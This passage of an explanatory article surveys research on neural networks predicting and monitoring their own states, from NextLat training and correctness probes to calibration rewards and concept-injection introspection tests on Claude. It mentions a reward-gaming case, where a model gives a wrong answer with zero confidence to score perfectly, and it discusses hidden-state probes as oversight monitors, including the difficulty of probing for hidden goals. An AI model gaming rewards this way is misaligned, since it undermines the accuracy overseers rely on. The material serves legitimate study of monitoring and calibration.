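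They then added the layer to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained only the new layer. At suitable depths, unfamiliar fiction and code had a higher hidden-state loss than multiplication tables, software licences or shuffled words. Hidden-state loss correlated reliably but very weakly with the difficulty of maths problems (r = 0.079). When the model had produced one right and one wrong solution to a school maths problem, the right one tended to have the higher hidden-state loss. But choosing the solution with the lower *next-token* loss already identified the right one 71% of the time.

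The measure tracks new information passing through one layer, which is not quite the same as computation. Herrmann and colleagues point out that repeating a random string raises the loss, because the network has to store the string to copy it. But a long calculation that ends in a yes or no might add very little to the loss.

Their predictor can also use every earlier code, so no single state has to summarize the past. Teoh and colleagues give this as one reason the method does not produce belief states.

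### Whether the predictor models the transformer or the text

NextLat is a self-modeling objective because its target is the network's own state. But the easiest way to predict that state may be to model what it represents. If hₜ encodes the taxi's location, a predictor can compute the next state by learning how each turn changes that location, which amounts to learning a map of Manhattan.

The transformer's architecture supports this reading. The model uses the earlier layers' states when it processes later tokens, but the final-layer state hₜ goes only to the output head. So once the next token is given, altering hₜ would change the predictor's output but not hₜ₊₁. The predictor relies on both states summarizing overlapping text, and doesn't reproduce the steps by which the transformer computes hₜ₊₁.

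More evidence comes from a task in which each token specified a permutation of five objects and the model had to track the resulting order. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 tokens, and it failed when tested on sequences of 36. Given only the transformer's state after the first token and then run on its own, the predictor was more than 95% accurate. An accurate model of the transformer would have reproduced its failures, but the predictor had learned the task's rule for combining permutations.

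The predictor comes closest to modeling the transformer when it is used for drafting, because a draft token is useful only if the transformer accepts it, even when the transformer is wrong. L_KL also rewards agreement with the transformer's own probabilities. But two good models of the same text will often agree even if neither models the other. Ordinary inference omits the predictor, so no component outputs or uses a prediction of the next state. Showing that some part of the remaining network represents the network's own processing would require finding activity that changes with the processing while the text stays the same.

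### Making hidden states easier to read

Predict-ahead training may still help an outside monitor. In a 2026 experiment, small transformers moving around a grid received only their own moves and the pattern of nearby walls, so they had to track their position. The experimenter froze each network and trained a linear probe to identify position from the hidden state. The probe scored about 0.71 with ordinary training and 0.95 with NextLat. A more powerful nonlinear probe could not recover the missing information from the ordinary network, and the gap widened in networks four times as large.

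Two versions of multi-token prediction did as well as NextLat, so the benefit came from predicting ahead and didn't require predicting the network's own state. NextLat's more compact states didn't reduce the resources needed for monitoring or make it more robust. If the effect carries over to large models, some may already have it, because *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with multi-token prediction.

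Such a probe could be useful for an agent whose permissions change during a task. If the agent's hidden state indicated that the user had withdrawn permission to delete files, a separate program could block the deletion. Training the probe requires examples with known answers, which were easy to generate for positions on a grid. Such examples would be harder to get for a hidden goal, and predict-ahead training does not specifically favor representing that goal in a form a probe can read.

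## How much of its own state a network can predict

NextLat's predictor makes errors that more training or a larger predictor might remove. Other errors in self-prediction would remain however large or well trained the network was. Which limits apply depends on the task:

- **Copying** a state that the network has already computed, as Premakumar and colleagues' networks could. This needs only enough output units.
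- **Predicting** a state before the network computes it, as NextLat does. This needs information about what will determine the state, and a quicker way to compute it.
- **Describing** the network's weights. These stay fixed after training, so a correct description remains correct.
- **Announcing** the network's next output when the network also reads the announcement, which then becomes one of the causes of the output.

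### Counting states

Suppose a network has N units that are each on or off, and k of them hold a description of the whole network's state. Those k units have 2ᵏ possible patterns, while the network has up to 2ᴺ states. If k is smaller than N and the network can reach every state, some states must share a description. With R reachable states, a complete description requires

2ᵏ ≥ R.

Take three units A, B and C, where C holds the description:

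| Relation between the units | Reachable states (ABC) | What C reveals |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | All 8 | Only its own value |
| C copies A, and B is independent | 000, 010, 101, 111 | A |
| C is on when A and B differ | 000, 011, 101, 110 | Whether A and B differ |
| C copies A, and B is the opposite of A | 010, 101 | The whole state |

In the second and third cases, if the four states are equally likely, someone who knows only C can guess the whole state correctly half the time. The description is complete only in the last case, where A and B are redundant.

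Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a similar limit for physical observers, who cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them, whether that system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, explains that an observer cannot tell two states of the whole system apart if both leave the observer in the same state. Such pairs must exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole system. The argument assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same, which is false in the last row of the table.

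Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, apply a related argument to any finite physical system. Specifying how a component works generally takes more bits than the component reads, so it cannot determine its own workings from what it reads. Adding a meta-level does not help, because the new component has the same problem. They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", but this doesn't follow, because a self-model can be incomplete without being false. In the second row of the table, for example, C gives no information about B but is always right about A.

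The theorem from Fields and colleagues also concerns what a system can learn by observing itself, so a designer could still give the system a description of itself. They respond that Rice's theorem rules out any general method for determining what an arbitrary program computes. But Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever. A feedforward network always finishes, so if it has finitely many possible inputs, someone could in principle determine what it computes by trying them all.

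### Predictions that change the output

Suppose a system reads a prediction p of its own output, which is either 0 or 1, and then outputs 1 − p. The prediction is always wrong, because neither value satisfies p = 1 − p. More knowledge or computing power would not make it correct. In *Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Michael Scriven discussed people who want to do the opposite of what is predicted, but one unit with a negative weight can produce the same behaviour.

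An onlooker who keeps her own prediction private can still predict such a system if she knows which prediction it will read, because she can predict the opposite. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) therefore argues that the paradox shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. For networks, the limit depends on the wiring and doesn't apply to a prediction that never reaches the output.

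Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, gives the general form of the argument. Let f(s, t) be system t's yes-or-no prediction about system s. Now suppose every system does the opposite of what it predicts about itself:

g(t) = not f(t, t).

No system in the collection can predict all of this behaviour, because each is wrong about itself. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the values f(t, t) lie on the diagonal of the table of predictions. The argument works for any set of possible answers, as long as some operation changes every answer, as "not" turns yes into no and no into yes.

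If p can be any number from 0 to 1, the operation 1 − p no longer changes every value. It leaves 0.5 unchanged, so a prediction of 0.5 is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the general rule. If f is continuous and maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself, then f(p) = p for at least one p in the set. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The conditions matter:

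- If the system outputs 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, f is not continuous and no prediction is correct.
- If only 0 and 1 are allowed, the set is not convex, and 1 − p again has no fixed point.
- If p can be any real number, the set is unbounded, and a system that outputs p + 1 always exceeds the prediction.

Banach's theorem, unlike Brouwer's, provides a way to find the fixed point, but it requires the stronger condition that any change in p changes f(p) by at most L times as much, for some L below 1. There is then exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly replacing p with f(p) converges to it. For f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, starting at 0.2 gives 0.68, 0.39 and 0.56, approaching 0.5. For f(p) = 1 − p, L is 1, and the same procedure starting at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8.

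Several different predictions can also be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the prediction in such a way that a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would each turn out to be accurate, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one the AI should publish.

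Rewarding a network for accurate predictions about itself may not make those predictions accurate. Suppose a network predicts that it will answer "yes" with probability p, reads that prediction, and then answers "yes" with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate prediction is 0.6. A standard scoring rule doubles the probability assigned to the actual outcome and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the predicted probabilities. Under this rule, predicting 0.6 scores 0.52 on average. Predicting 1 raises the true probability to 0.8 and scores 0.60 on average, so the network gets a higher score for a less accurate prediction.

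Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty when predictions have no influence on the outcome. They also show that several other ways of choosing predictions produce accurate or nearly accurate ones. One treats the outcome's probability as fixed at each training step, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient on the target. In this example, it would move the prediction towards 0.6.

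Donald MacKay made a related argument about people, beginning in 1957. He supposed for the sake of argument that the brain is a machine, that an onlooker could describe its state completely, and that any change in what a person believes changes that state. If the person came to believe the description, her brain would change and the description would no longer be accurate. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) held that onlookers can be right to accept such a description even though it lacks her "unconditional assent", meaning that the theory and data do not logically commit her to accept it.

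This argument assumes only that believing the description changes what it describes, so it holds even if she has no wish to defy the description. An onlooker might still find a description that would be correct if, and only if, she believed it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. Similarly, reading a description of its own activations changes a network's activations, so an accurate description has to account for its own effect.

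### How a program can contain its own description

A complete self-description may seem to require a description of the description, and so on without end. The following instruction avoids this:

*Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Following the instruction produces the instruction itself. The quoted phrase is used twice, once as text to write and once as text to quote, so it does not need to contain another copy of itself. Programs that print their own text in this way are called quines.

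Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that every general-purpose programming language has programs that print themselves. For any computable procedure h that turns every program into a program, the theorem says there is a program n that behaves exactly like h(n). If h turns each program into one that prints the original, then n prints itself. Yanofsky derives the theorem from the same scheme as the diagonal argument. The theorem requires a language that can express every computable function and a way to build fixed data into a program.

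A program can therefore obtain its own text and use it in any computation, including one designed to contradict its own output. If h turns each program into one that runs it and outputs the opposite, the theorem gives a program whose output is the opposite of its own output. This is not a contradiction, because the program never produces an output. It can run forever, simulating itself simulating itself without end.

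A network can in principle output its own weights, though trained networks don't automatically have this ability. The network takes the position of a weight as input and outputs that weight's value. If all weights and outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the outputs depend continuously on the weights, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some setting of the weights makes every output correct. But that setting may be useless. In many networks, for example, setting every weight to zero makes every output zero, and therefore correct.

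A quine prints its own source code but not its changing state, such as how much it has printed so far. The source code also doesn't show what the program will do with a particular input. Similarly, someone who had all of an image classifier's weights would still have to run it, or find a shortcut, to learn whether it will mistake the dog in a particular photo for a wolf.

### Popper and Wolpert on predictors inside the world

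Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine could not fully predict its own future, even under classical physics. His predictor is a physical machine, so it also has to predict how it will obtain and record information about itself. He argued that it could never hold a complete and current description of itself. Takács notes that Popper also drew on Gödel's work in logic. In that argument, the machine has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information, which Gödel's results make undecidable for it.

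The Gödel argument is the weaker of the two. A machine could respond to every such question with an error message, and it could easily predict that it would. The argument limits which mathematical questions the machine can answer, but that limit need not make its physical behaviour unpredictable.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) assumes much less. Its "inference device" has a setup, which is how someone configures it, and a yes-or-no conclusion. Both are facts about the universe that contains the device. The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion about whether the quantity has that value.

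No device can infer its own conclusion, because it would have to correctly answer "Is your answer no?", to which both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Two devices also cannot infer each other if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Someone could then set the first to answer "Will the second say yes?" and the second to answer "Will the first say no?" The first is right only if the two answers match, and the second is right only if they differ.

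These results need no assumption about chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power, and they hold even if the setup includes the correct answer. But they concern guaranteed correctness, so a device that gives a wrong answer in one of a million possible universes fails Wolpert's definition, although it might be an excellent predictor. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there could be a device that infers it, and notes that the limits often don't matter to someone interested only in particular quantities.

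*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2005) uses a diagonal argument to show that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. The standard is strict because a perfect observation must give the right answer whatever state the observed system is in, and the observer must be able to perform the same test with "yes" and "no" reversed.

### Speed and learning

A deterministic network can predict its own output without error by running an exact copy of itself on the same input, but on the same hardware the prediction arrives no sooner than the output would have.

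The recursion theorem also helps to show that there is no general shortcut for predicting a program's output. Suppose a predictor could take any program that runs for T steps and determine its output in half that time. Someone could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on that text and outputs the opposite of the prediction. For large T, this program would finish within T steps, and the predictor would be wrong about it.

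This rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but a particular network may have one, especially if some error is acceptable. NextLat's drafting is an example.

Learning creates another difficulty, because a self-model has to follow a system that keeps changing. Suppose an activation rises by 0.01 at each training step, and the self-model corrects 10% of its error per step. The error settles where the correction equals the rise:

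0.1 × error = 0.01, so error = 0.1.

When an activation keeps changing, the self-model's prediction lags behind it. Faster learning in the self-model reduces this lag but can also make the self-model follow random fluctuations. If the activation stops changing, the error fades. The lag is harder to avoid when the self-model shares weights with the rest of the network, because improving a prediction can also change the state being predicted. Predicting the weights after the next training step also requires the next batch of examples, which the network may not have seen.

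A monitor does not always get worse when the network it monitors changes. In the wagering simulations, the frozen second-order network kept working because the error signal it received still meant the same thing.

### Which limits bind real networks

The counting limit restricts real networks less than their size suggests. In a transformer with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 16-bit numbers, one hidden state can hold 65,536 bits. A text of 1,000 tokens contains at most about 16,600 bits, and if the weights and arithmetic are fixed, the text determines every hidden state in every layer. In principle, then, a single hidden state could store the whole text, and someone with the weights could use it to recover all the other hidden states. But that would mean running the transformer again, so the practical obstacle is computation rather than storage.

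The diagonal limit applies only where predictions can affect the output. It doesn't apply to Phua's agents, whose policy ignored the self-model, or to an outside monitor that reports only to an engineer. A language model can encounter it, because the model reads its own text. If a user asks the model to name which of two words it will write next and then write the other one, it cannot both follow the instruction and predict correctly. Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee a correct prediction here, because the choice between two words is not continuous. A model that predicts the probability of each word can still be accurate if its probabilities vary continuously with the prediction.

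A partial self-model avoids most of these limits because it doesn't have to distinguish every state. To predict whether an answer will be right, it only has to sort states into two groups, which takes one bit to record. In Wilterson and Graziano's ball game, six bits are enough to record which of 64 positions the spotlight occupies. A partial model can also use less computation than the network, and it may need less updating if the features it represents change slowly during learning.

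States with the same description may still differ in ways that matter. If C shows only whether A and B differ, and the network makes a mistake exactly when A is on and B is off, then C can rule out a mistake but not confirm one. A larger monitor that reads only C would do no better, but a monitor that also read A would always be right.

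## Language models trained to predict whether they will be right

One of the simplest partial self-models predicts only whether an answer will be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models at Anthropic to make this prediction before answering. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know".

### The P(IK) head

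To create the training labels, the researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, with enough randomness that its answers could vary. If 18 of the 30 were right, the target t was 0.6. They added a confidence head to the model, which produces a probability p at the last token of the question. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for Phua's confidence head, with t in place of the right-or-wrong label. When t is 0.6, the loss is 0.67 at p = 0.6, its minimum, and 0.98 at p = 0.9. Training adjusted the whole model along with the head, so it could also change the states that the head reads. Nothing else in the model used the head's output.

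The target measures how often the model answers correctly, which is not always the same as whether it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example: a model that responds to "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]" with a random number from that range will be right about three-quarters of the time, even if it doesn't know which numbers are composite.

The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. These AUROCs compare questions instead of single answers, and a question counts as known if more than half of its sampled answers were right.

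| Task | Head trained on trivia only | Head trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The trivia-trained head did better than chance on every new task, but its probabilities were often far too low. Its predictions also changed with information in the prompt. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame came before the question.

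### Probes, heads and stated confidence

Researchers now get trained confidence from a language model in three main ways:

| Design | Source of the confidence | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A simple function of a frozen model's hidden state | Only the probe |
| Joint head | An extra output of the model | The head and the model |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes after its answer | The model |

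A probe cannot alter the model, so if it can predict whether the model will be right, that information was already in the model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations from after the question but before the first word of the answer. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence did.

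Stated confidence becomes part of the text, so the model can use it when writing later tokens. To train it, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

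p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence q, so the average penalty is smallest when q = p. If p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.33 for stating 0.9, and 0.40 for stating 1. The self-fulfilling predictions described in the previous section are not a problem here, because the model answers before it states its confidence.

The reward for right answers is also necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. With the full reward, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right expects p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules would remove this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19,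 less than the 0 it could get by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

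| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, rewarded for right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second language model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, with the Brier penalty | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

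The Brier penalty gave the best calibration with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%), and its advantage in AUROC was largest on new tasks. On HotpotQA itself, an untrained readout of token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, though it was badly overconfident. Part of the gain in calibration came from an analysis the model wrote before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The comparison did not include a joint head like the one for P(IK).

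On maths, the second language model was better than stated confidence at predicting which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A short phase of supervised training closed this gap but lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%.

### Confidence that the model does not have to write

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, noticed that models stating a number tend to use only a handful of values, so many right and wrong answers end up with the same confidence. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and has the model leave a slot for its confidence after its answer. If z_H and z_L are the model's scores for these tokens at that slot, the confidence is

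c = 1 / (1 + exp(z_L − z_H)).

The program calculates c without sampling any text, so a squared-error loss can be backpropagated directly through the model. In the main run on maths with Qwen3-8B, CREDO had an AUROC of 0.93 and an ECE of 0.09. The method of Damani and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.83 and an average ECE of 0.16 over three runs. When the researchers trained on code and tested on maths, the ECE was 0.12 for CREDO and 0.17 for the method of Damani and colleagues.

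CREDO also uses its confidence during training, by giving more weight to answers whose outcome was surprising. In one run without this weighting, accuracy on maths was 72.1%, compared with 75.3% with it. This is a rare case of a monitor improving the main task, although it helps only during training.

Fan and colleagues also took a model rewarded only for right answers and replaced the confidence number it wrote with an average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Its AUROC on maths rose from 0.78 to 0.86, about the same as the 0.85 for the model trained with the Brier penalty when its confidence was read the same way. Most of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones was therefore present without any confidence training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise concludes that training improves how an existing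 signal is expressed in the text. It reports a fall in ECE from 0.38 to 0.05 with accuracy nearly unchanged. Better calibration can also come with worse discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), standard reinforcement learning improved ECE but lowered AUROC, unless supervised training came first.

### Hard questions or uncertain models

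A predictor can be accurate without any information about the model's state. If it learns that questions about obscure silent films are hard, it will correctly predict that most models fail them. It could also learn from a particular model's past results that the model is, for example, weak in chemistry, but an outsider with a list of those results could do the same.

A language model can learn to predict well whether other models' answers are right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this from the question and the answer, using eight models' answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.02. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.90, the same as that of a predictor trained on trivia. Its ECE there was much worse (0.11 compared with 0.02),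 but adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the trivia data reduced this to 0.03. It was also better at predicting whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers (0.87 compared with 0.84), though it had learned from about eight times as many examples.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, but one of their main comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks. Given only the questions, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model.

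Kadavath and colleagues had already run a stricter test, using questions that only one of two models could answer. The models, A and B, had the same architecture but different training data. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.46 to questions only it got right and 0.41 to those only B got right. Model B gave an average of 0.48 to the questions only it got right and 0.41 to A's. How hard the questions were for both models cannot explain why each gave higher scores to those it got right, but each might have learned which topics it was good at. To check, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's results. B predicted A's success as well as A did (both had an AUROC of 0.863), but A predicted B's success less well than B did (0.846 for A, 0.872 for B).

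Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the most thorough version of this test. They trained probes to predict a target model's success from one of three sources: the target's own activations, another language model's activations on the same question, or the output of an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers but does not answer questions. Over full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's.

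On questions where the two models differed, the target's own activations predicted its correctness better than the outside model's activations did in all nine factual comparisons. After the researchers added a larger outside model, the advantage in AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. It was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a signal that depends on whether the model retrieves the fact. In maths, the target's activations had no advantage, and on one dataset the outside activations usually did better.

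This test puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. They learned from all questions, and the outside model and the target usually succeed on the same ones, but the test uses only questions where one succeeds and the other fails. Any sign of the outside model's own success in its activations therefore misleads the probe. The result is good evidence that hidden states carry information specific to one model, but that information is less useful to a monitor than the result suggests, because in practice a monitor faces all the questions.

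Probes can also track something other than correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined cases where a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained on correctness often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. This is a flaw if the probe is meant to detect mistakes, but it suggests that the probe picks up the model's own judgement of its answer and not just the difficulty of the question.

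### Training on questions about one's own behaviour

Models can also predict things about themselves other than their confidence. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces nine tasks in which a model predicts its own behaviour and the prediction is checked by running the model. The tasks include predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer, and how often its code would use a certain function. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a misleading sentence to a maths problem would not change their answer, but the answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

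A model whose answers rarely change can score well by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall rates. If 5% of answers change, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but scores zero after this subtraction.

They then used reinforcement learning on questions from about 100 other datasets, rewarding each correct self-prediction. Average skill rose in all three models they trained (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). Reinforcement learning on one task often helped with others, though unevenly, while supervised training on the same data did not transfer reliably. They also trained the models on longer conversations, in which the model had to predict how a judge would rate its behaviour after an edit. This improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the short tasks but made Qwen worse.

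Zeng and colleagues had the models predict each other to test whether they were drawing on private information. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B predicted themselves better on one task. The researchers conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports that, on average, models without such training predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is compatible with Zeng's result because one strong model can still predict another better than that model predicts itself.

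### When explanations follow behaviour

Labels for this kind of training can go out of date, because training a model to describe its behaviour may change the behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what a model learns from old labels. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer to a question would change without a certain cue, such as a hint that the answer is A. The labels came from the model's behaviour before training. The loss was

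L = L_explanation + λ L_behaviour,

where the second term penalizes the model for moving away from its original answers. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat, so on some questions the labels no longer described it.

On those questions, the explanations mostly matched the model's new behaviour rather than the labels it had learned from. This happened 79% of the time with hints on exam questions, 82% with moral judgements of a user's story and 63% with refusals of requests. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling. Without the second term, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

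Guo and colleagues suggest that coupling requires the labels to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. When they kept updating the labels but made a fixed share of them wrong at random, coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct and collapsed at 60%. But it survived training on labels from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's original labels only 53% of the time, although the explanations became less accurate. No single threshold for agreement fits both results, and they report that varying the learning rate also produced evidence that agreement doesn't fully explain coupling.

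The coupling extended to behaviour that the explanation training never covered. The researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions in invented words, without explanations of those answers. In 90.5% of cases, the model could then correctly say how its answers would change without the hint. On new nonsense questions, it could do so in 79.8% of cases. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers predicted this behaviour only at chance.

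These results may arise because the model works out its answer as usual and then reports it, since each explanation question includes the original question. To test this, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another at many positions and layers. Copies that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because both outputs depend on the same text, but it was only 0.53 in the model trained without the behaviour term. A model that reuses its ordinary computation in this way doesn't need a separate description of itself that could go out of date. It would also have an advantage over outsiders only where they cannot do the same computation. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, so their results don't show whether broader training would produce the same coupling.

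## Whether later layers of a transformer already monitor earlier ones

Guo and colleagues' models seemed to describe their behaviour by computing an answer as usual and then reporting it. Their later layers used states computed by earlier layers, as happens in every transformer on every token, whatever its training. If this counted as monitoring, ordinary language models would already have what designers of second-order networks try to add.

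### What reading establishes

Every later layer of a transformer can read what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, and attention lets later tokens read the stored states of earlier ones. Information can therefore move up through layers and along to later tokens in any order. If it climbs m layers and moves along n tokens, one step at a time, the number of possible routes is

(m + n)! / (m! n!).

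This count is 10 for three layers and two tokens, and 184,756 for ten of each. A writer known as Janus argued from it that nothing in the architecture prevents a language model from introspecting on its earlier states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) later put this argument into a prompt and found that it changed a model's reports about itself.

Janus is right that later layers can access the information in earlier ones. But each layer of any deep network takes input from the layer below, including the upper layers of Hinton's family-tree network, so if access were enough, all deep networks would monitor themselves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, using sentiment classification as an example. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its own hidden states to do so, yet nobody concludes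 that it introspects on them. To count as monitoring, the later computation must be about the earlier state, not only about the film.

This objection shows that later layers don't count as monitoring earlier ones just because they read their output. Transformers might still monitor themselves, because a network with access to its own states might also have learned to represent them.

### Evidence that would count

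Suppose a hidden state represents Paris. The text may have mentioned Paris, or the model may have recalled it as the capital of France or guessed it. A later layer that uses this state to work out that the answer is in Europe needs only the content. A monitor would track the state's source or reliability separately from its content. Its signal would differ between a recalled Paris and a guessed Paris but be similar for a guessed Paris and a guessed Rome. The signals that predict whether an answer will be right come close to this, though many of them partly reflect how hard the question is.

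Even an accurate report about an internal state can have a trivial cause. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. It might detect interventions reliably without representing anything as an intervention. They suggest three kinds of further evidence:

- The signal generalizes. If it means "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
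- Other parts of the model use it as information about processing, for example to hedge an answer.
- It can be separated from its usual cue. Researchers could test the threshold rule with large states that nobody altered and altered states of normal size.

They don't treat knowledge of a state's source as essential. A monitor could represent the content of a model's state without representing its source, and a simple detector could learn the pattern that interventions typically produce.

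### Injecting concepts into Claude

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report changes to their own activations. To obtain a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer injects the concept:

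h′ = h + αv,

where v is the vector and α the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when a concept was injected at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, with a strength of 2. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from what it had already written. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

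A yes-or-no question makes the test harder to pass by accident, because a vector for bread might make the model talk about bread but has no obvious connection to the answer "yes". Injecting the same vectors did not produce more affirmative answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The vector might also make the model say yes because that answer leads to talking about bread, so Lindsey tried a prompt that let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate was 18%, about the same as before.

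Random vectors were harder to detect. Even when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, the model detected them on only 9 of 100 trials, so detection must depend on more than the size of the disturbance.

Lindsey sets four requirements for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own written output. It must also derive from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about bread". Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last requirement, which separates monitoring a state from merely using it.

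### Telling earlier states from text

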